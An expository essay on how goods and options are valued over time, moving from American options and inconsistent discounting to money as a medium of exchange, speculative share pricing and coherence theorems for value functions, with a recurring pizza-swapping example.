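*A short note on American option prices* (Lindskog, 2012) gives a proof that a holder who wants to get out of a call early should sell it instead of exercising it. To illustrate, suppose a call has a strike price of 50, the share trades at 60, and a bond that will pay 50 on the expiry date costs 48 today. An investor buys the call and the bond, borrows a share and sells it. On the expiry date she must return a share. If the price is above 50, she uses the money from the bond to exercise the call and breaks even. If it is below 50, she buys a share in the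 market and keeps the difference. Since she cannot lose at expiry, any profit from setting up the trade would be free money. To rule this out, the call must cost at least 60 − 48 = 12, whereas exercising it now would bring in only 10.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London (2016) give two reasons why the holder of a call gains by waiting. She keeps earning interest on the strike price, and she is insured against the share price falling below it. A dividend is a reason to exercise early, because only the share's owner receives it. David would have a similar reason if he enjoyed having pepperoni on the table during the last round. Keeping the mushroom for that round gives him an expected gain of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so he should swap at once if he values the enjoyment more than that.

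The notes also describe a manufacturer who buys one-year calls on copper to protect himself against a price rise, then exercises them after six months because his stocks are running low. The usual reasons for waiting don't matter to him, since he will use the copper rather than sell it. Lindskog's version of the theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to assets that give no dividends or other benefits before expiry. Even so, if he can sell the calls for more than their exercise value, he would do better to sell them and buy copper in the market.

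An option can also gain value as time passes. Lyuu (2025) shows in lecture slides that a European call on a share without dividends always loses value with time, but a European put may gain. If a share is almost worthless, the right to sell it for 50 in a year is worth about 48 today and approaches 50 as the date gets closer, because the holder is waiting for money she cannot claim yet. With an American put, she could take the 50 now. Lindskog proves that an American call is worth at least as much as an otherwise identical one that expires earlier, because its holder can copy whatever the other holder does. Extra time can therefore reduce an option's value only if the agent holding it has to wait to use it.

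The Imperial College London notes price an American put by backward induction, which they identify as Bellman's method, and David values his pizza the same way. But David takes his probabilities from his own beliefs about offers, whereas the notes use probabilities that give the share the same average return as money in the bank. Black and Scholes's formula also leaves out the share's expected return, because under their assumptions an investor can cancel out the risk of an option by trading in the share. David cannot cancel out the risk that no vegetarian comes, so the value of his pizza depends on his beliefs.

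### Changing tastes and inconsistent discounting

*V* can change without a change in *u*. Mushroom would also lose value if David stopped liking sausage, but that would be a change in *u*, and the David of an hour earlier might not approve of the choices that followed. When *V* changes only because the deadline is closer or he has learned something, the earlier David has no reason to object. With three rounds left, David would already say that he ought to prefer pepperoni when one round is left, and he does prefer it when that time comes.

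Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, shows that people can drop their plans even though everything has turned out as they expected, if they discount future events by how far away they are. A person might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and then the weight she gives it doesn't change as the day approaches. But if she gives it less weight because it is still a long way off, the weight will probably grow.

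Suppose David can have pepperoni pizza tomorrow, which would give him 2 units of pleasure, or sausage pizza the day after, which would give him 4. He counts today's pleasures in full, tomorrow's at 0.4 and those of the day after at 0.3. Today, the pepperoni counts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the sausage for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so he plans to wait for the sausage. Tomorrow, the pepperoni will count for 2 and the sausage for only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he will take the pepperoni. He will have learned nothing new, and he will like each pizza as much as before.

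In Strotz's model, people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate, which he calls the harmony case. David does this with a discount factor of 0.9, so a pleasure on the day after tomorrow counts for nine tenths as much as the same pleasure tomorrow, whether he compares them today or tomorrow. A deadline does not cause inconsistency either, because it falls on the same date whenever David thinks about it.

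Backward induction works out today's value from tomorrow's, which assumes that an agent compares later outcomes in the same way at every stage. Inconsistent discounting violates this assumption even when time is part of the state. If David discounts at 0.4 and then 0.3, he would rank the two pizzas one way today and the other way tomorrow. He can still predict what he will do, but he can no longer use tomorrow's value to work out what today's should be.

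Strotz describes two strategies for people who see the problem coming. One is *precommitment*, in which they rule out the later choice or arrange a penalty for making it. He thinks this is why some people join Christmas savings clubs despite the low rates of return. In the pizza example, David would give up as much as 0.4 today, the difference between 1.2 and 0.8, to make sure he waits for the sausage. The other strategy is *consistent planning*, in which they choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. If David cannot bind himself, he has to leave the sausage out of his plans. Strotz calls people who never see the problem "spendthrifts."

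### Committing to a policy

Strotz thinks precommitment isn't even more common because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them willing to pay to keep their options open. Uncertainty also affects what kind of commitment is worth making. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent whose values change over time will probably have to commit to a policy rather than a fixed set of preferences.

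Suppose David has pepperoni and will get one chance to swap it for mushroom, with one round left after the swap. He has to leave early, so he asks a friend to decide for him. The street is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the friend will be able to watch it for two rounds before the offer comes. David gets 2 if he tells the friend to prefer pepperoni, and can expect 1.9 if he tells the friend to prefer mushroom. If he tells the friend to swap only after seeing at least one vegetarian, he can expect 2.12. A fixed ranking of the two pizzas can't do as well, because the right choice depends on information David doesn't have when he gives the instruction.

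A full set of instructions would cover every number of rounds. The table shows how confident the friend must be that the street is busy before accepting a take-it-or-leave-it offer of mushroom for pepperoni.

| Rounds left after the swap | Accept if the probability of a busy street is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never accept |
| 1 | 58.3% |
| 2 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 10.3% |
| 4 or more | Always accept |

With two rounds left, for example, the friend should accept after one round without a vegetarian, when the probability is 35.7%, but refuse after two such rounds, when it is 23.6%. The instructions stay the same all evening, although the friend will sometimes prefer mushroom and sometimes pepperoni. They are still a commitment, because David decided in advance what the friend should do in each case.

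Holders of American options also need a rule that depends on time. Lyuu notes that the exercise boundary, the share price at which the holder should exercise, shifts with time. As expiry approaches, the boundary never falls for a put and never rises for a call. If the share is at 40 in both January and June, the holder of a put may therefore be right to keep it in January and exercise it in June.

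A contract between John and David also has to account for how many rounds are left. If both know that the chance of an offer is 0.3, they agree to swap pepperoni for mushroom with two rounds left but not with one. A contract that ranked mushroom above pepperoni for the whole evening would make them accept the swap with one round left too, at an expected loss of 0.4 for John and 0.1 for David. They can avoid this loss if the contract gives a separate ranking for each round. The pairs of pizzas on which they disagree may also differ from round to round. If they are also unsure about the street, each round's ranking has to depend on how many vegetarians they have seen.

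## Goods accepted only to be traded on: models and experiments in economics

In the pizza examples, the chance of a sausage offer was a fixed number such as 0.3. The vegetarians wanted the mushroom pizza to eat, so their willingness to trade did not depend on what anyone else would do. In many markets, however, willingness to trade depends on what others will accept. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her supplier to accept it, and the supplier has a similar reason. Economists use the term *medium of exchange* for something that people accept in order to pass it on. To work out its value, an agent has to predict what other traders will accept, and they are making the same kind of prediction.

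### An economy without barter

Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On money as a medium of exchange*, built a model in which the traders' own choices determine which goods become media of exchange. Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *More on money as a medium of exchange*, restate the model and extend it. There are three goods and three types of trader, in equal and very large numbers:

| Type | Consumes | Produces |
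|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 1 | Good 2 |
| 2 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
| 3 | Good 3 | Good 1 |

Trading continues forever. A trader can store only one unit of one good at a time and each round pays a storage cost, which is lowest for good 1 and highest for good 3. In each round, traders meet in random pairs and swap goods if both agree. Traders who get the good they want consume it at once, gain utility *u*, and then produce another unit of their own product at no cost.

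No two types can barter their own products. Type 2 wants the good 2 that type 1 makes, for example, but can offer only good 3, which type 1 does not consume. If traders accepted only goods they consume, nobody would ever trade. Type 2 can easily solve this by swapping good 3 for good 1, which is cheaper to store, and later offering good 1 to type 1. Type 1 has a harder choice. She can keep good 2 until she meets a type 2 trader who has good 1, or she can take good 3 from type 2 and offer it to type 3. She has no use for good 3 except to trade it, and it costs more to store than good 2.

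### When type 1 accepts the costlier good

Suppose that type 2 always swaps good 3 for good 1 when he can, and that type 3 never accepts good 2. Type 3 traders then always have good 1 to offer. Let *p* be the share of type 2 traders who have good 3; the rest have good 1. Let *V*₂ and *V*₃ be the values to type 1 of ending a round with good 2 or good 3, let *c*₂ and *c*₃ be her costs of storing them, and let γ be the discount factor.

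If she has good 2, she can trade only when she meets type 2, which happens with probability one third. He offers her good 3 with probability *p*, which she may refuse, and otherwise good 1, which she consumes. So

*V*₂ = −*c*₂ + (γ/3)[2*V*₂ + *p* · max{*V*₂, *V*₃} + (1 − *p*)(*u* + *V*₂)].

If she has good 3, she can trade only when she meets type 3, who always gives her good 1 for it:

*V*₃ = −*c*₃ + (γ/3)[2*V*₃ + *u* + *V*₂].

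These are Bellman equations of the kind David used, with storage costs as negative rewards. To find the point where she is indifferent, set *V*₂ equal to *V*₃. The terms for future value then cancel, and she prefers good 3 whenever

*c*₃ − *c*₂ < *p* · γ*u*/3.

The left side is the extra cost of storing good 3 for one round. The right side is her gain from being more likely to consume in the next round. With good 3 her chance is one third, since she can trade with any type 3 trader. With good 2 it is only (1 − *p*)/3, since she needs a type 2 trader who has good 1.

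Suppose that *u* is 100, γ is 0.9, and storage costs her 1 per round for good 2 and 11 for good 3. If *p* is 0.414, the gain is 0.414 × 30 = 12.4, which is more than the extra storage cost of 10. Solving the two equations gives a value of 171.5 for good 2 and 176.1 for good 3. If she could never trade again and had to store the good forever, good 2 would be worth −10 and good 3 −110. The prospect of trade therefore reverses her ranking of the two goods.

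### Probabilities that depend on acceptance

The share *p* depends partly on what all the type 1 traders do, so type 1 can't take it as given in the way David took the number of vegetarians. If type 1 traders refuse good 3, a type 2 trader has to trade his good 3 to a type 3 trader for good 1, then trade that to a type 1 trader for good 2. Each step has a one-in-three chance per round, so he spends equal time with each good and *p* is one half. If type 1 traders accept good 3, some of them will be holding it instead of good 2. A type 2 trader with good 1 then has to wait longer to get good 2, so more of his type have good 1 at any time, and *p* falls to √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

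With the numbers above, accepting good 3 is worth 15 per round to a type 1 trader if the others of her type refuse it, and 12.4 if they accept it. If the extra storage cost is above 15, they all refuse, and if it is below 12.4, they all accept. But at a cost of 13.5, she should accept good 3 if all the others refuse it, and refuse it if they all accept. Kiyotaki and Wright found no equilibrium for costs between 12.4 and 15 because they considered only cases where all traders of a type follow the same fixed rule. Kehoe and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which only some accept. At a cost of 13.5, about 49% of type 1 traders take good 3, which makes *p* exactly 0.45 and the two goods equally valuable.

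David could start from the probabilities, compute the values and derive his policy from them. Here the policies also determine the probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each trader's policy is best given the probabilities that all the policies together produce. Each trader still solves a Bellman equation, but her solution is right only if the others behave as she assumed.

In this example, good 3 becomes less attractive to type 1 traders as more of them accept it. Acceptance can also reinforce itself, so the same tastes and costs can support more than one equilibrium. Kehoe and colleagues give conditions for this when storage costs differ between types. Suppose good 3 costs type 1 traders 9 more to store than good 2, but costs type 2 traders only 1.5 more than good 1, and good 2 costs type 3 traders 13.5 more than good 1. In one equilibrium, type 2 accepts good 1 and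 type 3 refuses good 2, as before. In another, type 2 refuses good 1, so type 3 traders can get good 3 from type 2 only by offering good 2. About half of the type 3 traders therefore accept good 2 when they can get it. Because some of them then have good 2 to offer for good 3, type 2 does better to keep good 3 than to swap it for good 1. Type 1 accepts good 3 in both equilibria.

The number of such steady patterns is finite except for special combinations of costs, so the model does not allow every good to become money in all circumstances. But Kehoe and colleagues also construct equilibria in which the traders' choices cycle, so that a good serves as money at some times and not at others, even though tastes, costs and the number of traders stay the same. A foreseen change in other people's policies can therefore change a good's value, as a deadline or news did for David.

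### A token that nobody wants

The extreme case is an object that nobody consumes. Kiyotaki and Wright show that their economy also has equilibria in which such a currency circulates as the general medium of exchange, and that introducing one can make people better off. A simpler example shows how its value depends on acceptance. Suppose someone offers David a token for a mushroom pizza that he would otherwise eat, for a utility of 1. From the next round on, he has a 0.3 chance in each round of meeting someone with a sausage pizza, who will accept the token with probability *a*. With a discount factor of 0.9, the token is worth

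1.08*a* / (0.1 + 0.27*a*).

If everyone accepts tokens, this is 2.92, and David should give up his pizza. If nobody does, the token is worth nothing and he should eat the pizza. He breaks even when *a* is about 12%. Now suppose the people with sausage pizzas face the same choice as David, between a pizza worth 1 to them and a token worth whatever others will give for it. Then everyone accepting tokens is an equilibrium, and so is nobody accepting them. The token's properties and people's tastes don't determine which will happen, so David would also need to know what people expect of each other to know what the token is worth.

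If everyone knows which round is last, nobody will accept a token in that round, because it will be worthless afterwards. Nobody then has a reason to accept one in the round before, and so on back to the first. A mushroom pizza does not lose its value this way, since the vegetarians want to eat it and David can eat it himself.

### Experiments with people

*Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Ochs and Duffy, 1999) tested whether people learn to use the goods that the Kiyotaki–Wright model predicts they will. A trader's strategy is *fundamental* if, apart from the good she consumes, she accepts only goods with a lower storage cost than the one she has. A *speculative* strategy includes accepting a good with a higher storage cost because it is easier to trade, as type 1 does when she accepts good 3. The subjects strongly tended to play fundamental strategies, even when speculation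 would have paid them more. Ochs and Duffy conclude that the payoffs subjects had already received mainly drove their choices.

The earlier figures suggest why past payoffs are a poor guide here. Type 1 loses an extra 10 to storage in every round she holds good 3, but two times out of three she gets nothing to consume in the next round. Counting only the next round, good 3 is better than good 2 by an average of just 2.4 per round, while a single successful trade has a present value of 90. If she judged the goods only by comparing her results, she would need about 2,000 rounds with each before the gap was even twice its standard error. Someone who worked out where to find good 1 could conclude that good 3 is better without trying it.

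People do accept goods for resale in other experiments. *A Search-Theoretic Classroom Experiment with Money* (Hazlett, 2003) adapts Ochs and Duffy's set-up for teaching and reports that students spontaneously begin to use one of the consumption goods as a medium of exchange. In *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange* (Camera and Casari, 2014), subjects sometimes needed help and could sometimes help an anonymous stranger at a cost to themselves. Without money, they did not develop a norm of helping each other. When the experimenters introduced worthless tokens, subjects began to trade help for tokens, and cooperation increased.

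Accepting a token in that experiment meant paying a real cost for something useful only in later trades, so the subjects in the earlier experiment were probably able to value a good for what they could trade it for. They may have refused good 3 because they had a tolerable alternative. A type 1 trader who refuses good 3 can still sometimes get good 1 from type 2, so she may never notice that she could do better.

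Experiments can also help show which of several equilibria people choose. Duffy and Puzzello (2013) used a model with one equilibrium in which people trade with money and many in which they give each other goods without payment, expecting others to do the same. Some of the gift-giving equilibria would have left everyone better off than the monetary one, but the subjects settled on money. They also did better than subjects in a version without money, who could only give gifts, so money seems to have helped them coordinate.

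The last-round problem matters in the laboratory because every session has to end. Jiang, Norman and colleagues, in *Is Money Essential?*, used models with a finite number of rounds, some with a monetary equilibrium and some without. Currency significantly raised output and welfare in the models with a monetary equilibrium, but not in the others, where subjects had no good reason to accept it. A known end therefore does not rule out money in every model.

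### Learning traders in a 1990 simulation

In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy* (1990), Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent replaced the rational traders with simple learning programs. These were classifier systems, devised by the computer scientist John Holland, which choose between if-then rules according to how well each has done before. A rule might be to swap good 2 for good 1, or to consume whatever good the trader has.

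QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an online lecture, rebuilds the simulation in Python. There are 50 traders of each type, and all traders of a type share one set of rules. In the basic version, each set has 72 rules for trading and 12 for consuming. The program keeps a running average of each rule's net earnings, and when several rules apply, it uses the one with the highest average. When a trader consumes something, the program credits the payoff to the consumption rule and passes part of that rule's score to the trading rule that supplied the good. It also passes part of each trading rule's score to the consumption rule from the round before. Over many rounds, credit moves back from consumption to the trades that led to it. Backward induction has a similar effect, but it requires knowing the probabilities in advance, and these traders don't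 know them.

In the first economy, the storage costs of goods 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 1 and 20, and the utility of consumption is 100. For type 1 traders, storage costs are 19 higher for good 3 than for good 2, while even very patient traders would gain at most 100/3 × 0.5 = 16.7 per round from having good 3. Type 1 traders should therefore refuse good 3, and they do in QuantEcon's run. After 1,000 rounds, all type 1 traders have good 2, all type 3 traders have good 1, and type 2 traders have good 1 about 53% of the time, compared with 50% in theory.

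The second economy raises the utility of consumption to 500, so good 3 is now worth at least 500/3 × 0.414 = 69 per round to a patient type 1 trader, far more than the 19 it costs. In equilibrium, type 1 traders would have good 3 about 29% of the time, but in the simulation they never have it at the end of a round. The holdings of all three types are the same as in the first economy.

The reason is their consumption rules. Type 1's rule for good 1 is specific and has a very high score. For any other good, the strongest rule is to consume whatever the trader has. A type 1 trader who got good 3 would therefore consume it for no utility and be unable to trade it for good 1. As a result, the trading rule that accepts good 3 gets no credit for the trade that might have followed. The learning traders resemble the David who looked ahead when he took a mushroom pizza but was then myopic about keeping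 it, except that they never learn to take good 3.

Marimon and colleagues attribute this to inexperience. Their traders are supposed to maximise their long-run average payoff, but they can behave very myopically early on because the averages have not had time to settle. The program then experiments too little afterwards. Early myopia may not be the whole explanation. In another economy, where both kinds of equilibrium exist, their traders followed a speculative pattern after 500 rounds but had moved to the fundamental one by round 1,000. QuantEcon's traders reach a similar end point but move within the first 50 rounds, so the timing depends on details of the program.

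In another economy, the program hands out 48 tokens, which cost nothing to store and which nobody can consume. Every type of trader learns to use them as currency, trading goods for tokens and tokens for goods. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem, since a trader who swaps a good for a token saves the storage cost at once, and so has a reason to take tokens even if it gives no weight to later trades. Good 3, by contrast, is worth taking only for what it brings later. As with Ochs and Duffy's human subjects, learning from past payoffs works well when the good that is useful in trade also costs less to store.

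### Investors who disagree

Traders in the Kiyotaki–Wright model gain from exchange because they want different goods. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) show that resale can add to an asset's value even if everyone wants the same thing from it. Their investors all want money, but they draw different conclusions from the same information. Harrison and Kreps call behaviour speculative if the right to resell a share makes investors willing to pay more for it than if they had to keep it forever.

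In their example, a share pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period, and money one period later is worth 0.75 as much as money now. Two classes of investor are each certain of their own view. Class 1 puts the chance of a dividend next period at 1/2 if there was none this period and at 1/3 if there was one. Class 2 puts these chances at 1/3 and 3/4, respectively. Class 2 believes that dividends come in runs, while class 1 believes that one dividend makes another less likely. The table shows the share's value to each class if investors have to keep it, and its price when they can trade.

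| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, holding for ever | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Class 2, holding for ever | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Market price | 1.85 | 2.08 |
| Who owns the share | Class 1 | Class 2 |

(The paper prints the last price as 2.04, but its exact figure of 27/13 rounds to 2.08.)

Since class 2 values the dividends more highly in both cases, one might expect it always to own the share, at prices of 1.45 and 1.91. But at those prices a class 1 investor could buy after a period without a dividend, wait for the next dividend, collect it and sell to class 2 for 1.91. By her own probabilities this plan is worth 1.75, so she would pay more than 1.45. Class 2 investors can foresee this. If they can sell to class 1 for 1.75 when the dividends stop, a share bought after a dividend is worth 2.03 to them. That in turn raises what class 1 will pay, and so on. The prices stop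 rising at 24/13 and 27/13, where each is the most that either class will pay given the other:

*P*₀ = 0.75[½*P*₀ + ½(1 + *P*₁)]

*P*₁ = 0.75[¼*P*₀ + ¾(1 + *P*₁)]

Here *P*₀ is the price after no dividend and *P*₁ the price after a dividend. The first equation uses class 1's probabilities and the second uses class 2's, because in each case the class that is more optimistic about the next period buys the share. A class 1 investor who buys at 1.85 pays a trade premium of 0.51 over what the dividends alone are worth to her. Even the class that values the dividends more would pay at most 1.45 if it had to keep the share. If all investors had the same beliefs, the right to resell would add nothing to this lowest equilibrium price.

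Each class thinks it is selling to people who pay too much, and they cannot both be right. If class 1's probabilities are the true ones, a class 2 investor who pays 2.08 and sells one period later gets back an average of only 1.69 in present value. Each investor's valuation of the share is correct given her beliefs, as David's values were, but the price does not show what the dividends will actually be worth.

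The result depends on the assumptions that investors do not mind risk, that each class has enough money to buy all the shares, and that nobody can sell a share short (borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less). If short selling were allowed, the pessimists could bet against the share and the price would not simply follow the optimists. Harrison and Kreps believe that speculation would still occur but would be harder to see. They also make what they call the "heroic" assumption that everyone correctly foresees the price in every future situation.

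If trading never ends, these are also only the lowest of many possible equilibrium prices. Suppose investors expect the price to include an extra 0.1 today and 0.133 next period, growing by a third each period. They are then willing to pay the extra 0.1, because next period's 0.133 is worth 0.1 today. After ten periods the extra amount is 1.78, although the dividends are the same as before. Like the value of David's token, this bubble exists only because people expect it to, and it cannot start if everyone knows that the share will be worthless after a certain date.

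The premium that comes from disagreement persists even when the end date is known, provided there is still time to resell. If the share has two dividend dates left and has just paid nothing, class 1 investors would pay at most 0.61 to hold it through both dates, and class 2 investors at most 0.52. The price is 0.73 because class 1 investors expect to sell to class 2 investors if the share pays a dividend on the first date.

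## What consistency requires of a value function

David and the investors used Bellman equations to work out what a good was worth. The same equations can test values that an agent already has, which is useful if David copied his figures from a friend or misremembered one of them. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth treats an agent's stored values as a *cache*, the programmer's word for results that a program keeps to avoid computing them again. A cache is *coherent* if its entries are consistent with one another, as correctly computed values would be.

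### Checking stored values

Wentworth begins with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A stored list with 3, 5 and 11 in a row must contain an error, whatever the rest of the list holds, because 3 + 5 is 8. The Bellman equation checks a value function locally in the same way. With a 0.3 chance of a sausage offer in each round, mushroom's value should equal 1.2 plus 0.7 times its value with one round fewer. The table applies this check to the faulty entry from earlier, the 1.5 that David had stored for two rounds.

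| Rounds left | Stored value | Value computed from the row above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.53 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 2.971 | 2.25 | 0.721 |
| 4 | 3.280 | 3.280 | 0 |

The wrong entry fails its own check, and it also makes the correct entry below it fail. David should therefore start with the failure closest to the end of trading. Once he changes 1.5 to 2.53, every row passes.

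The row for zero rounds has no such check, because no trading comes after it. If David had stored 2 there and computed the rest from it, he would have 2.6, 3.02 and 3.314 for one, two and three rounds, and every later row would still pass. These are John's values, since John's utility is 2 for mushroom and 4 for sausage. Both men's values satisfy the same equation because it describes the offers, and terminal utility enters only as a condition at the final time. If the zero-round row is right and all the others pass, the whole table is right, since each row follows from the one above it.

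Someone who knows which offers are possible can therefore test an agent's values without knowing what it wants. They could tell that 1.5 is wrong because David is free to keep his mushroom pizza, so an extra round of trading cannot make it worth less than 1.9. A wrong value does not always cause a wrong choice, so Wentworth's conclusion that a system whose values fail the check does not maximise any utility function over final states is slightly too strong. If David had stored 2.4 for two rounds, the entry would fail the check, but he would still correctly prefer mushroom to pepperoni at that point.

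Wentworth expects his argument to hold approximately for agents that are approximately coherent, but does not work this out. For stored values, if the zero-round row is exact and every other entry is within ε of the figure computed from the row above, the entry for *n* rounds is within *n*ε of the true value. This is because averaging and taking a maximum never enlarge an error. With an ε of 0.05, David's figure for three rounds can be wrong by at most 0.15.

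Wentworth thinks ideas that spread well are a common source of bad entries in people's stored values. Someone may hear that spreading the word about a cause is very important, store a high value for doing so, and pass the message on, even if this leads to nothing they want.

### A cycle at a single time

An observer can often see what an agent does but not what values it has stored, if it has any. Wentworth therefore also asks whether any coherent value function would fit a given policy. His example is an agent that has a cookie, a carrot or a pizza at time 1 and can keep it or swap it. The agent always swaps the cookie for the carrot, the carrot for the pizza, and the pizza for the cookie.

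Let *V*₂ be the value of each food at time 2, after the swap. What follows depends on how the agent treats ties, and Wentworth considers two rules. Under the stricter rule, the agent always takes the option with the highest value and chooses at random when there is a tie. This agent never chooses at random, so there are no ties, and

*V*₂(carrot) > *V*₂(cookie), *V*₂(pizza) > *V*₂(carrot), *V*₂(cookie) > *V*₂(pizza).

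Put together, these would make the cookie worth more than itself, so no value function fits the policy.

Under the looser rule, the agent must never choose a lower-valued option over a higher-valued one, but it can break ties as it likes. Each > becomes ≥, so the three foods must have the same value. A useful value function may still fit if the agent also deals in other goods whose values differ. But if cycles like this link all the goods, the only value function that fits gives everything the same value. Wentworth calls this function trivial because it fits every policy under the looser rule.

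The argument works only if all three comparisons concern the same time. David did not contradict himself when he swapped pepperoni for mushroom and later swapped back, because mushroom had lost value in between. Similarly, if an agent goes from cookie to carrot on Monday, to pizza on Tuesday and back to the cookie on Wednesday, an observer would need to know what offers it expected before calling it incoherent. To find a contradiction at a single time, the observer has to know what the agent would have done with foods it did not have.

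### A theorem about final outcomes

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to choices over many steps. Their agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps and cares only about its final state. Each action leads to one definite next state, the agent always knows which state it is in, and its policy can depend on both the state and the time. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between all final states, namely those whose choices contradict one another in a way that links every final state to every other.

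One way to prove this is to draw arrows between final states. From any state at any time, the policy leads to one final state. If it leads to X when the agent could have reached Y instead, we draw an arrow from X to Y.

1. The policy is optimal exactly when *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y) for every arrow from X to Y. If one arrow breaks this condition, the agent could have done better from some starting point. If none does, the agent always reaches the best final state open to it.
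2. Suppose the arrows lead from X to Y and also back from Y to X, perhaps through other final states. Then *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y) and *u*(Y) ≥ *u*(X), so the two are equal. If this holds for every pair, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same utility.
3. Now suppose there is some pair for which no chain of arrows leads from X to Y. Give a utility of 0 to X and to every final state that arrows lead to from X, and a utility of 1 to all the others, including Y. No arrow leads from a 0 to a 1, so by step 1 the policy is optimal, although the utilities are not all the same.

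Wentworth and Lorell instead use the Bellman equation to work backwards from the end. They describe a contradiction as choosing A over B from one state and B over A from another. The theorem holds only if longer cycles, such as the one with the cookie, also count as contradictions, and the last step of their proof treats them that way.

For an example with three states, suppose David has a mushroom, pepperoni or sausage pizza, and a stall will let him swap it once for either of the others before he eats. The table gives four of his possible policies.

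| If he has mushroom, he ends with | If he has pepperoni | If he has sausage | The policy is optimal only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | Sausage | Sausage | He likes no pizza better than sausage |
| Sausage | Pepperoni | Sausage | He likes sausage and pepperoni equally, and mushroom no better |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage | He likes all three equally |
| Pepperoni | Sausage | Mushroom | He likes all three equally |

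In the third row, David never swaps anything, just as a rock would not, so nobody could take money from him by trading. But he is still not getting what he wants unless he likes all three pizzas equally. Wentworth and Lorell use a similar example to show that coherence does not depend on whether a trader can exploit the agent.

David has 27 possible policies. Six, including the last two in the table, are optimal only if he is indifferent between all three pizzas. The other 21 are optimal for some unequal utilities, but 18 of those require him to be indifferent between two pizzas that he likes at least as much as the third. If he is never indifferent, only the three policies that always end with the same pizza can be optimal, so the theorem is stronger than it may look from the first six policies alone.

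What we can infer about David's preferences from his policy also depends on which trades are available. If the stall accepts sausage pizzas but has none to give out, and David always keeps the pizza he has, then he must like mushroom and pepperoni equally, but he may like sausage more than either. If there is no stall, we can't infer anything about his preferences from the fact that he keeps his pizza.

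### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes no chance is involved. David, who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, may swap pepperoni for mushroom with two rounds left because he prefers a 51% chance of sausage and a 49% chance of mushroom to certain pepperoni. If he ends up eating the mushroom, an arrow from mushroom to pepperoni would wrongly imply that he likes mushroom at least as much as pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell think random moves between states are easy to add. Each choice then reveals a comparison between averages, not between two final states.

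Wentworth and Lorell consider it a much bigger problem if the agent cannot see which state it is in. Suppose David has a closed box that contains either mushroom or pepperoni. A stallholder who knows which it is offers to swap it for the other. David prefers pepperoni and thinks mushroom is more likely, so he accepts. His policy turns each into the other, which by the theorem would wrongly imply that he likes them equally. They write that hidden states destroy the proof, since it no longer makes sense to assign values to states that the agent cannot tell apart. David could assign values to his beliefs about the box, as he did with the busy and quiet streets, but then an observer would have to know his beliefs to judge his choices.

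The theorem also rules out little behavior unless different routes can lead to the same state. A reader's comment under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives the example of someone who can enter a building by the front or the side door and then choose between two prize rooms. If she picks room A when she comes in by the front and room B when she comes in by the side, she seems to contradict herself. But if the description of each final state includes the door she used, there are four final states instead of two, and she may just like going straight ahead. When every state includes its whole history, no two routes lead to the same state. If the agent also always starts from the same place, whatever it does is the best way to reach the state it ends up in.

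One might reply that the world does record most things, at least in people's memories. Another comment gives the example of someone who cares what a history ledger will show in 2050. If he can alter the ledger, he can do as he likes for 25 years and then change the entries, so many routes lead to the same final state. If nobody can alter it, he effectively cares about what happens along the way, and the final state is just a way of expressing this.

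### Whether any behaviour can pass

The remaining assumption is that the agent gets no reward before the end, and critics of coherence arguments have concentrated on it. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Richard Ngo agrees, and Grace (2021) restates the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. Her example is a creature that twitches on the ground. If its utility is 1 whenever it does what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise, then every twitch maximises its utility. The same reasoning applies to more ordinary behaviour. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but she may just have wanted a few days in Paris.

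The same thing can happen with David's faulty table. Suppose he dislikes holding a mushroom pizza with two rounds left, a reward of −1.03, but enjoys holding one with three rounds left, a reward of 0.721. The value of mushroom is then −1.03 + 2.53 = 1.5 with two rounds left and 0.721 + 2.25 = 2.971 with three, and the table passes every check. These rewards are the differences in the last column, so the apparent errors in his arithmetic could equally be his tastes.

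This works for any table of values. Let *V*(*s*, *t*) be any numbers at all, and let the reward for action *a* in state *s* at time *t* be

*r*(*s*, *a*, *t*) = *V*(*s*, *t*) − Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1).

Adding the expected value of the next state to this reward gives *V*(*s*, *t*) for every action, so the numbers satisfy the Bellman equation. A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* derives a similar result for problems without chance, though its formula has the sign reversed. All actions are still tied, but subtracting 1 from the reward of every action except the one the policy prescribes makes that policy the only optimal one. Any policy can be made optimal this way, so the theorem rules none out.

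Wentworth and Lorell accept that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, but they reply that coherence concerns utility over something specific, such as the state of the world at some distant time. They compare this to electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a region with no charges. Similarly, an agent's choices are constrained while nothing it cares about is happening and it acts only for the sake of what comes later. They argue that a system whose behaviour is incoherent with respect to distant outcomes can still be described as a utility maximiser, but its utility has to come mostly from things close to its actions.

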